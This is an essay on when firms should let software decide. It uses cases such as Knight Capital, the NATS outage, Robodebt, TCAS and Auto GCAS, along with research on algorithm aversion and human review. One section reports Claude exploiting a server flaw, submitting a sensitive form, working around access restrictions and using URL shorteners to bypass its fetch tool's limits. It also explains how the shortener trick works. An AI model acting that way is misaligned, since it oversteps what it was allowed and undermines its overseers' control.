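Restarting did not help either, because the plan stayed at the front of a queue that removed a message only after the program had finished with it. Each time engineers reconnected the program, the queue sent the same plan and the program stopped again. After about four hours the engineers called Frequentis, which found the answer in roughly 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27. Meanwhile, staff had typed in plans by hand at about 60 an hour, compared with the usual 800 in a busy period. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million, though it led to no reported safety incidents.

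NATS and Frequentis argued that testing could not reasonably have revealed the problem. The program had handled 15 million plans, and the failure needed four conditions at once, including two waypoints with the same code on either side of Britain and no British exit point in the original plan. That combination was rare, but more than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another, and NATS had required in its design document that the software handle duplicates. Frequentis missed that requirement when it wrote the code.

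An addendum to the review weakens the defence further, because it shows that people had foreseen the general problem. The 2018 version of the program contained a separate test that would have caught the nonsensical result, sent this one plan to a person and let the program carry on with the rest. Frequentis left the test out when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS did not know the test had existed until June 2024.

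### How the damage grew

In all three cases, a rule lost a safeguard it depended on. Power Peg lost its counter, the flight-plan program lost its test for nonsense, and income averaging lost the recipient's agreement and other evidence. Each rule looked the same afterwards because its safeguard was written elsewhere, so a manager who reads only the rule that makes the decision can easily miss this kind of loss.

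Once a rule is wrong, the damage depends on how long it runs:

$$\text{total harm} = \text{errors per minute} \times \text{harm per error} \times \text{minutes until it stops}$$

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, making roughly 89,000 trades a minute and losing an average of about $115 on each. At those averages, stopping the software after one minute would have limited the loss to about $10 million. Robodebt worked far more slowly, affecting about 8,000 people a month, but its harm accumulated over more than four years.

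A rule's errors can also be harder to notice than people's. Disagreements between insurance adjusters can reveal mistakes, but Robodebt's calculation gave every student with the same earnings the same false debt, so comparing their cases would not have revealed the error.

Knight needed an automatic stop for its router. It already had one that shut down trading once losses passed a limit, but only for certain strategies in one trading group. NATS had a stop that was too broad, since one bad flight plan shut down the processing of all the others. NATS argued that the software could not determine whether the fault lay in one plan or in many. Frequentis added that setting a plan aside could cause errors later, because updates to a flight overwrite earlier messages about it. The review panel heard these arguments and still concluded that the system should have been able to isolate the bad plan.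 The panel seems right, because a program could set aside every message about the one flight, alert an engineer, and shut down completely only if several flights failed in a row.

An automatic stop needs some measurable sign of trouble, so it would not have caught Robodebt. A trading position of billions of dollars is visibly abnormal, and so is a flight shown leaving a place before it arrives there, but a false debt of $5,525 looks just like a real one.

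### When the software outranks the controller

Airliners carry a program called the traffic collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until each one will be closest. This is roughly the distance between the two aircraft divided by the speed at which they are closing. Two aircraft six nautical miles apart and closing at ten nautical miles a minute have about 36 seconds. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS alerts the crew when the time falls below 48 seconds. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend".

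On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* gives the sequence of events. One controller in Zurich was working at two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision alarm and the telephones. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

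The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS advisory to descend. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories, and all 71 people on the two planes died.

Both crews did what their airlines had trained them to do. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller's instructions and treated TCAS as an additional aid, while DHL's manual gave priority to TCAS. According to the FAA, the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS. They would probably also have missed each other if both had followed the controller, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev was more than 1,100 feet below that at impact. The collision is therefore strong evidence that every crew must give priority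 to the same source, but only weak evidence that the software's judgement was better.

There were good reasons to choose TCAS. It coordinates both aircraft at once, while a controller has to speak to them in turn. It does not depend on ground equipment, which was partly out of service that night. The German investigators also pointed out that it issues an advisory only when the controller's efforts to keep aircraft apart have failed or are not working well enough. Seventeen months before Überlingen, a controller in Japan had mixed up two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller and ignored a TCAS instruction to climb, while the other aircraft descended as its TCAS advised. The pilots saw each other in time to avoid a collision, but the violent manoeuvre seriously injured nine people.

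In March 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, strengthened its procedures to stress that pilots should follow an advisory and never manoeuvre against it. The changes took effect that November. Engineers also changed the software, and a version published in 2008 can reverse its instructions in more situations, which helps when one crew flies the wrong way. Pilots still carry out the software's decision by hand, but neither the crew nor the controller is supposed to debate it first.

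### Pulling up before the ground

Automatic ground-collision avoidance goes further, because the software itself flies the aircraft. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. On its *Auto GCAS* page, Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Some of these pilots were disoriented or concentrating on a target, and others had passed out in a hard turn.

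Engineers first used warnings to keep fighter pilots from flying into the ground. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) identified needless warnings as the main weakness of the existing systems, because pilots soon learned to ignore them. Timing is part of the problem. Suppose it takes three seconds to pull up and a pilot needs two more to hear a warning and react. The warning then has to sound five seconds before impact. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose and are often within five seconds of the ground while in full control, so the alarm keeps sounding needlessly. Software that pulls up by itself can wait until three seconds remain. Almost no pilot in control would still be diving at that point, so taking the person out of the loop reduces false alarms.

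The system compares the aircraft's position and likely path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. It then returns control to the pilot (Aviation Today, 2018). The pilot can override it at any point. Its developers' aims were, in order of priority, to do no harm, to stay out of the pilot's way, and to prevent collisions. A system that pulled up needlessly in combat could get a pilot killed, and pilots would soon switch it off.

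Research on automatic ground collision avoidance took nearly three decades. In one test campaign, the aircraft made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, or roughly one every five minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since then, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the count at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. In one of these cases, a student pilot lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the software pulled the aircraft out of its dive as the student came round.

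Both organisations helped to develop the system, so they have an interest in its reputation. However, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports that it significantly reduced these crashes in military fighters after manual systems had proved inadequate. Other air forces are still adopting it. In December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to install it in the country's F-16s.

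In 2018 Boeing and Airbus had no near-term plans to introduce the technology in civilian aircraft, despite its success in fighters. LeClair and colleagues want it in light aircraft, where an experimental version produced few needless activations in 61 hours of test flying. They argue that regulators must still establish that unsafe behaviour is very unlikely and that needless activations are rare. Evidence from fighters is not enough, because light aircraft have different pilots and weaker engines.

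### Why these systems earned authority

TCAS and the ground-collision system each do one narrow job, which is to watch for a danger they can measure in seconds. Neither decides where the aircraft should go or whether it should fly. Once the danger is real, there is too little time to consult anyone. Engineers tested both systems for years, and governments evaluated TCAS in normal airline service before its use spread. A needless climb usually disrupts the flight for a few moments, while missing a necessary one can kill everyone on board.

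Robodebt had almost none of these features. The department was pursuing debts up to five years old, so it had time to ask for payslips. It could not tell from a person's average income whether a debt was real, and a mistake was serious for the person who received the bill.

Knight's case is harder because electronic trading is too fast for people to approve each order. But that speed is also a reason for an automatic limit, since only software could have stopped the router in time at 1,500 trades a second. A program that blocks all orders once a position passes a set amount would also be fixed-rule software acting without approval. Like the ground-collision system, it would have a narrow task and a danger it can measure. The SEC faulted Knight for not having such a limit. A firm can thus have good reason to let software stop trading even where it should hesitate to give software more authority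 to trade.

The flight-plan program's failure is the hardest of the three to explain away, because the program had a narrow task and years of service. But the fifteen million flight plans it had processed were almost entirely ordinary, so they gave NATS little information about how it would handle a difficult one. The F-16 testers, by contrast, repeatedly dived at the ground on purpose.

### Why the cases do not add up to an error rate

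Nobody can tell from these cases how often fixed-rule software fails. Investigators wrote about Knight's router because it failed, and no regulator publishes a 70-page report on a program that ran normally. The choice of cases can make such software look dangerous, if they are all famous failures, or almost infallible, if they are all about pilots it saved.

The error rate in a single case can vary widely depending on what is counted. One of Knight's eight servers was faulty. The fault affected 212 customer orders, a tiny share of the firm's business, but generated 4 million trades. Robodebt's error rate is also hard to determine. The government settled a class action that covered about 430,000 debts. Those debts were unlawful because of the method used to calculate them, but some of the amounts may have been right by luck.

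iTnews Asia's *Duplicate waypoint name caused UK air traffic outage* described the British failure as a "one in 15 million chance". This divides one failure by the number of plans that came before it. But the rate depends on which plans arrive, as it did with the refund program's slow parcels. An airline that flew that exact route daily would have stopped the 2021 version daily. If the 15 million plans go back to 2018, some of them also went through the earlier version, which could have dealt with the Paris flight.

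The count of rescued pilots has a similar gap. It depends on a judgement that the pilot would not have pulled up in time, and it doesn't include the number of opportunities. Calculating a rate would require the hours flown by aircraft with the system, the crashes that happened despite the system, and the number of times it took control from a pilot who was in no danger.

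## Why are managers reluctant to hand over control?

A manager who has read about Knight Capital has an obvious reason to keep a person in charge. Psychologists have found a less justifiable reason, called algorithm aversion, which is a preference for a human judge over an algorithm that performs better. People often turn away from a formula after watching it make mistakes, even if they have also watched a person make worse ones. This shows up clearly in experiments with small bonuses at stake, but it is less clear that it explains the behaviour of managers, who can lose far more than a bonus.

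### After watching a formula err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran the best-known experiments, the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), with university lab volunteers and online workers. In three of them, participants played a business school admissions officer. They read eight facts about a real past student, such as test scores and work experience, and guessed the student's eventual class rank as a percentile. A statistical model also predicted the student's rank from the same facts. Participants then had to bet on either the model or a person for a round of official forecasts. In the first study, the round had ten forecasts, and each one within five percentiles of the student's actual rank paid $1.

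The researchers varied what people saw before the bet. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned how each turned out. Another group made 15 forecasts of their own and got the same feedback. A third group saw both sets of results, and a control group saw neither.

The model outperformed people in every group. Its forecasts correlated 0.53 with the students' actual results, compared with 0.16 for people's forecasts. The other two studies used an easier task, ranking US states by the number of airline passengers who departed from them. The model's correlation was 0.92 on this task, compared with 0.69 for people, whose average error was nearly twice the model's.

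But people who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had watched both the model and the human, 83% of whom had seen the model do better. Seeing the human make mistakes did not significantly reduce the number of people who bet on the human.

In the first study, participants also estimated how often each forecaster would be within five percentiles of the correct answer. The last row of the table shows the actual rates, calculated from the bonuses each forecaster would have earned.

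| What participants had watched | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Their own forecasts | 48% | 27% |
| The model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| *Real rate* | *18%* | *14%* |

Everyone was too optimistic about both forecasters. People who watched the model cut their estimate of it sharply, which made that estimate more accurate, but they stayed too optimistic about themselves. Some of this difference may be ordinary disappointment, since they had expected more of the model than of themselves. But disappointment does not explain why people who watched both forecasters were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though on average they still rated it above themselves. Across the studies, most people who had equal confidence in the two forecasters chose the human, so the model had to look clearly better before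 people would bet on it.

People also thought the model was better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, while humans were better at learning from errors and improving with practice. When the forecasts were about students, they also thought humans were better at spotting exceptions, as in Meehl's broken leg example. This is a fair objection to a model whose numbers never change, but the model still made the better forecasts here.

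Overconfidence played a part as well. In the second study, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles, an easier target than five. They trusted the model about as much as the other participants did, but they trusted themselves more and chose the model less often. Many managers work with similarly loose targets. A claims manager who rarely finds out exactly how far off a settlement was has little reason to doubt their own judgment.

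The fourth study replaced the participant's own forecasts with a stranger's. Seeing the model's forecasts still made people less willing to bet on it, but they seemed more willing to bet on it against a stranger than against themselves. This compares separate studies, so it is only suggestive. If the difference is real, managers who now make a decision themselves will tend to be the most reluctant to hand it over.

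### A little control

In one experiment, disclosing a model's error rate before people saw it fail was not enough to persuade most of them to use it when they could not adjust its forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, told 288 participants that a model for predicting school students' percentiles on a maths test was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants then chose between the model and their own judgement for 20 forecasts, with a bonus of up to $5. Of those who could not adjust the model's forecasts, only 32% chose it.

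Two other groups had the same choice but were allowed to change the model's forecasts. One could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and 76% of them chose the model. The other could completely overrule ten of the 20 forecasts, and 73% chose it. People in the first group moved the forecasts by an average of 4.7 percentiles, less than half of what they were allowed. Both groups forecast more accurately than the group that could change nothing, mainly because far more of them used the model. Any accuracy they lost by changing its forecasts was small compared with what people lost by not using it.

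In further experiments in the same paper, allowing larger adjustments did not make people more willing to use the model. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied and did not lose confidence in the model after it erred. Over repeated rounds, people whose adjustments were limited made better forecasts than people who could adjust freely.

Participants responded to being able to adjust the model's forecasts, almost regardless of how much they could change them. This is the strongest sign in these experiments that the reluctance is not simply caution. Someone worried that the model might go badly wrong should care a great deal about how far they can correct it, because moving a forecast by ten percentiles helps little if it is 60 percentiles out.

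This finding is useful to firms but easy to abuse. If an insurer let adjusters change the software's repair estimates by up to $100, they would probably accept the software more readily, but they still couldn't correct an estimate that was wrong by $40,000. Allowing small adjustments can help a firm win acceptance for software that already works, but the firm still needs a way to stop the software when it fails.

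### When people prefer the machine

Later research suggests that people do not dislike algorithms in general. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise. People moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. This is broadly consistent with the earlier studies, because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail, and Dietvorst's control group, who had not either, also began with more confidence in the model than in themselves. However, professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

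Xin Qin and colleagues pooled 442 effects from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants, in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025). They concluded that people favour AI when they believe it is more capable than a person at the task and don't think the task calls for attention to someone's individual circumstances. If either condition isn't met, people tend to prefer a human. Detecting fraud in a large set of transactions usually meets both conditions, while a job interview usually doesn't meet the second.

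On this account, a customer should readily let the refund program decide an ordinary kettle claim, but would want a person when asking a lender for leniency after losing a job. Both conditions concern beliefs, though, which can be wrong. A manager may think a task needs individual attention when that attention adds nothing to accuracy, as with the student grades that Meehl's clinicians and counsellors predicted.

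The seriousness of a decision matters too. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023), Ibrahim Filiz and colleagues asked people to choose between a human expert and a more accurate algorithm for jobs ranging from reading medical scans to picking recipes. People rejected the algorithm more often when the consequences were serious, which is when accuracy matters most. Filiz and colleagues treat this as a harmful mistake. They would be right if accuracy were the only difference between the expert and the algorithm, but people may also worry that a computer reading scans would make the same error on every patient in the hospital, and an accuracy figure does not address that worry.

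### What firms said in 2026

Surveys of firms mostly cover AI agents, which today usually means language-model agents, so the reluctance they record is towards a newer and less predictable kind of software. Many of the same firms have readily let fixed-rule software block cards and pay invoices for decades.

The sharpest fall in trust appears in a survey by VentureBeat, a trade publication, of its own readers and panel members. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the results. The survey asked whether firms let agents make certain changes to live software based on automated tests alone, with no human review, or were building systems to allow this within a year. Among firms that use autonomous agents, the share answering yes fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future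 rose from 20% to 42%.

The August survey had 140 respondents, and about 118 of them worked at firms with autonomous agents. The 56% would have a margin of error of about nine points even if a sample of that size were random, and these respondents chose to take part. July's respondents were a separate group and included fewer people with the final say on AI purchases. That difference does not explain the fall, since the yes answers among final decision-makers alone dropped from 88% to 61%. Still, few companies rewrite their release procedures in a month, so some of the change probably reflects who happened to answer.

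The 56% also includes the 24% of firms that were still working towards allowing unreviewed changes. The other 32% already allowed them, but only for particular low-risk agents or changes.

One result suggests that managers have good reason to be cautious. Among respondents whose firms tested agents before release, 61% said that, in the past year, at least one agent or language-model feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. Plumb does not establish that these failures caused the loss of trust, but a manager who has lived through one knows from experience that passing the tests does not rule out failure after release.

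Blake (2026), in *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*, reports figures from KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, on technology company leaders. The share who said their firms had identified high-risk uses in which AI may not decide by itself rose from 22% to 67% in a single quarter. In the second quarter, KPMG (2026) surveyed 100 senior leaders in each of three industries, all at American organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. If the next survey was the same size, the increase amounts to about 45 people.

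Across all industries the change was much smaller. The share of firms in KPMG's survey that had marked out high-risk uses where agents could not act autonomously rose from 43% earlier in 2026, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, to 49% in KPMG's own third-quarter results. KPMG also found that 63% of firms required people to validate agents' outputs in early 2026, up from 22% a year before. These numbers are easy to confuse with the technology figures, but they measure a different kind of caution, because a firm can require validation of routine outputs without banning autonomous decisions anywhere. KPMG sells advice on managing AI, which gives it an interest in finding that firms take governance seriously.

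Meanwhile, firms kept handing agents more work. The share of KPMG's respondents building, testing or deploying agents rose from 53% to 62% in one quarter, and the share confident that they could manage AI risks at scale rose from 57% to 73%. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from large organisations were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Managers are using more agents while deciding more explicitly which actions still need a person, so they do not seem to be turning against the technology.

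### An agent that found a way round

In October 2026 managers got a public example of what those limits are for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude, the company's language model. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get past limits in its web-fetching tool.

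A URL shortener turns a long web address into a short one that forwards to the same page. If a tool checks only the address it receives, and not where it forwards, a short link can let through a request that a limit would have blocked at the original address.

Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

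Anthropic assessed the real-world impact of all the cases it had found as minimal, but a manager who read about the sensitive form would understandably still hesitate. Suppose a shop's agent filed a fraud report about an honest customer without asking anyone. The shop could apologise and withdraw the report, but it could not give back the investigator's lost hours or undo the customer's distress. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company, which knows the model best, responded with a blunt limit, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

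Managers also worry about failures that did not occur in these cases. An agent can take an authorised action in the wrong amount, such as refunding $40,000 for a $40 kettle. Errors can also spread. Blake warns that an agent could misread an ambiguous instruction and pass bad data to dozens of other systems before any monitor raises an alert.

Fixed-rule software shares some of these dangers but not all. The refund program could never submit a form on somebody else's website, because its five lines contain no such action. It can do only what somebody has programmed it to do, so unauthorised improvisation is a poor reason to distrust it. But fixed-rule software can still get amounts wrong and spread errors. Knight's router bought billions of dollars of unwanted shares without improvising. A manager who becomes wary of all automation after reading about Claude is worrying needlessly that the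 refund program will improvise, and perhaps overlooking the errors it can make.

### Who gets the blame

Anthropic's incidents did little damage but drew a lot of attention. The company briefed the White House and notified every agency involved, and Engadget covered the story in Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026). Few executives would want a headline like that about their own firm. The person who approved an agent can therefore face consequences far greater than the harm done by its mistake.

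This gives managers a motive that is neither a misjudgement of the software nor concern for the firm. Suppose clerks get 80 of 1,000 claims wrong and a program would get 50 wrong. When a clerk errs, the clerk usually answers for it, and the manager takes the blame in perhaps one case out of ten. When the program errs there is no clerk, and the manager who installed it takes the blame half the time. The manager then answers for eight mistakes a month under the clerks and 25 under the program:

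$$80 \times 0.1 = 8 \qquad 50 \times 0.5 = 25$$

Refusing the program makes sense for the manager but is bad for the shop and its customers. Better accuracy would barely change this. At those rates of blame, the manager would be better off using the program only if it made fewer than 16 mistakes in 1,000 claims.

There is little direct evidence that fear of blame makes managers reluctant to hand over control. Dietvorst and colleagues cite work by Victoria Shaffer and colleagues (2013) in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person. That research concerned doctors and patients, and a board of directors may judge a manager differently. Fear of blame can also encourage people to use algorithms, because an official who can point to a computer may find it easier to avoid responsibility for an unpopular decision. The laboratory participants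 who bet against the model had nobody to answer to, so algorithm aversion can arise without fear of blame.

A firm can reduce the problem by agreeing on an acceptable error rate before deploying the software and recording who accepted the rate. The manager is then accountable only if errors exceed it. Legal responsibility is a separate question.

### When refusal is prudent

In the betting experiments, choosing the human over the model was a mistake. The model did better on average in every group, and a bad forecast cost a participant about a dollar and could not cause another bad forecast. Managers face different conditions, and two of them can make it reasonable to refuse the software even when it has the lower error rate.

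One reason managers are reluctant is that a single failure can cost more than a program saves in years. If a program makes 30 fewer mistakes a month than a shop's clerks, at $60 each, it saves the shop $1,800 a month. A single failure costing $500,000 would wipe out 23 years of those savings. A trial lasting a few months would measure the savings well, but the failure would almost certainly not happen during it.

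The other is that a program's errors can arrive together. Suppose a shop handles *n* claims a month, each has a chance *p* of going wrong, and the errors on any two claims have a correlation of *ρ*. A correlation of 0 means that one error makes another no more likely, and 1 means that all the claims in a month go right or wrong together. The number of errors varies from month to month with a standard deviation of

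$$\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

If clerks process 1,000 claims a month and err independently on 8% of them, they make around 80 mistakes a month, with a standard deviation of about 9, and almost never more than 110. A program might err on only 5% of claims in the long run, but get every claim right in 19 months out of 20 and every claim wrong in the other, when the courier changes its date format. Its standard deviation would be about 218. Even if the correlation between its errors on different claims were just 0.05, the standard deviation would be about 49, over five times the clerks'.

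The program makes fewer errors on average, but it may still be the worse choice if its errors cluster in numbers the shop's staff can't handle. If they can correct 150 wrong decisions a month, they will always keep up with the clerks' errors, but in one month in 20 the program will make more than they can correct. Customers will then wait months for their money, and some will give up.

This argument has limits. A thousand identical mistakes are easier to notice than 80 scattered ones, at least when they have a visible effect such as a flood of complaints, and one correction can fix them all. People's errors can also cluster. Twenty clerks trained from the same faulty manual will all wrongly refuse the same kinds of customers. A manager who worries about clustering should ask for an automatic limit, such as a halt when a day's refusals exceed twice the usual number, before rejecting a program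 that does better on average.

Prudent and biased managers should behave differently. A prudent manager will be stricter about payments that nobody can recover than about refunds that the shop can correct next week, and will relax once a working limit is in place. The surveys mostly suggest prudence, since firms reserve bans for high-risk uses and make exceptions for low-risk ones. A biased manager will insist on approving $5 refunds, or will drop a program over one error without asking how many errors the clerks make. Failing to ask is probably common. In the first betting study, people with no experience of the task expected to come close 37% of the time but did so only 14% of the time. A manager who has never had a sample of the clerks' decisions checked may overestimate their accuracy by just as much.

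Few of the experiments involved managers who could lose a job or face a lawsuit over the result. Dietvorst and colleagues cite two surveys of professionals that come a little closer to those conditions. Robert Fildes and Paul Goodwin (2007) surveyed 149 professional forecasters, in industries from cosmetics to banking, and found that many used no algorithms or gave them too little weight. Nada Sanders and Karl Manrodt (2003) surveyed 240 firms and found that those using algorithms made smaller forecasting errors. The algorithms may have reduced the errors, or well-run firms may be more likely both to use algorithms and to forecast carefully in other ways.

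## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Managers who are nervous about letting a program make decisions alone often have a person approve each one. This reduces errors only if the reviewer catches more of them than they introduce by overturning good decisions.

Suppose the refund program makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. The reviewer checks every decision and catches 120 of the errors, but also reverses 98 of the 9,800 decisions that were right. This leaves 80 errors that the reviewer missed and 98 that the reviewer created, for a total of 178, which is 22 fewer than before the review. At three minutes a decision, the review takes 500 hours, or nearly 23 hours for each net error removed.

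Let *e* be the share of the program's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if the corrections outnumber the wrongful reversals:

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,f \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f < \frac{c\,e}{1-e} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.02}{0.98} \approx 1.2\%$$

If a missed error and a wrongful reversal do equal harm, a reviewer who reverses more than about 1.2% of the good decisions leaves the shop worse off than it would be with no reviewer. If a missed error does five times as much harm, the limit rises to about 6%. The limit falls as the program improves. If the program's error rate drops to 0.2% and the reviewer still catches 60% of errors, the limit is about 0.12%, or one good decision in 830.

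Some real reviewers are far from these limits. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) describes an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions with the help of an AI system's predictions. Those who saw only the predictions overruled 57.7% of the wrong ones, close to the 60% in the example, but they also failed to follow 27.6% of the right ones. At those rates, a radiologist's review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong in at least about a third of cases.

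### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation (*g* = −0.23, with a margin of error from −0.39 to −0.07).

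The most important factor was whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One research team used the same set-up for several tasks, two of which show this contrast.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
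|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. In fake-review detection, for example, people who are bad at spotting the fakes are also bad at spotting which of the AI's verdicts are wrong.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of these experiments are a fair test of a human in the loop. The result is a problem for a firm that adds a reviewer to improve accuracy, because firms tend to automate the tasks that software does better than their staff. The problem is also easy to miss, because people with AI did much better than people without it (*g* = 0.64). A trial that compares unaided clerks with clerks who use the program will therefore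 look like a success, even if the program would have done even better alone.

Results varied widely between experiments, and researchers chose the tasks, so the averages poorly predict results in any one office. The experiments also date from January 2020 to June 2023. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so adding a person probably makes results worse on more tasks now.

A more hopeful reading is that the participants never had a chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026; first posted December 2025) reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the pooled results in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice, and never told participants which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, people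 and AI together did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and in the other conditions they did slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. That makes sense, because an explanation helps only people who can find out whether such explanations tend to come with right answers. But the 0.30 comes from 24 results, and no study randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the papers that gave feedback may have differed in other ways.

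Experienced professionals don't always use AI advice well. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays, either from the image alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Because most conditions had no definitive diagnosis, the researchers scored both the radiologists and the AI against the pooled judgement of five senior chest radiologists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, while seeing the patient's history did.

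The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, which made them more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated its prediction as separate evidence, although both readings came from the same X-ray.

An example with invented numbers shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia (odds of 1 to 9), and a certain shadow is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. The radiologist sees the shadow and multiplies the odds by four. The AI has detected the same shadow and reports a raised risk, so the radiologist multiplies by four again.

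$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 = \frac{4}{9}\;\;(31\%) \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{9} \times 4 \times 4 = \frac{16}{9}\;\;(64\%)$$

There is only one shadow, so the right answer is 31%. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its prediction. They would send few cases to a radiologist who has seen it, unless training can correct the two mistakes.

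### Following bad advice and refusing good advice

Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking, takes two forms, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a clerk approves a wrongful refusal because the screen recommends it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, such as a forged receipt. People can also reject correct advice, and one reason is algorithm aversion.

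Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, observed both tendencies in an experiment with 2,784 online workers. The workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, but the researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Workers caught 82% of the spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures that came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke one of the task's rules for what counts, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction about emissions from electricity, and 79% of workers rejected it.

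This pattern is a problem for anyone reviewing a rule-based agent. Such software's errors mostly come from a rule that somebody wrote badly or applied where it did not fit, and seldom from swapped digits. The workers were worst at catching these rule errors.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. Whether the first three figures workers saw were all right or all wrong also made little difference. When workers had to correct any figure they rejected, they rejected fewer, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it and were more accurate overall.

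That last result may not carry over to ordinary work. Four of the seven figures that counted towards a worker's score were wrong, which favoured sceptical workers. Beck and colleagues found that these workers also rejected more correct figures. If 2% of figures were wrong instead of 57%, those extra rejections could easily outweigh the extra errors they caught.

Experts doing their own jobs seem less prone to automation bias than online workers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists four studies that found no such bias, and all four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the studies that did find it also used experts and realistic tasks, but their evidence was much weaker than that of the others.

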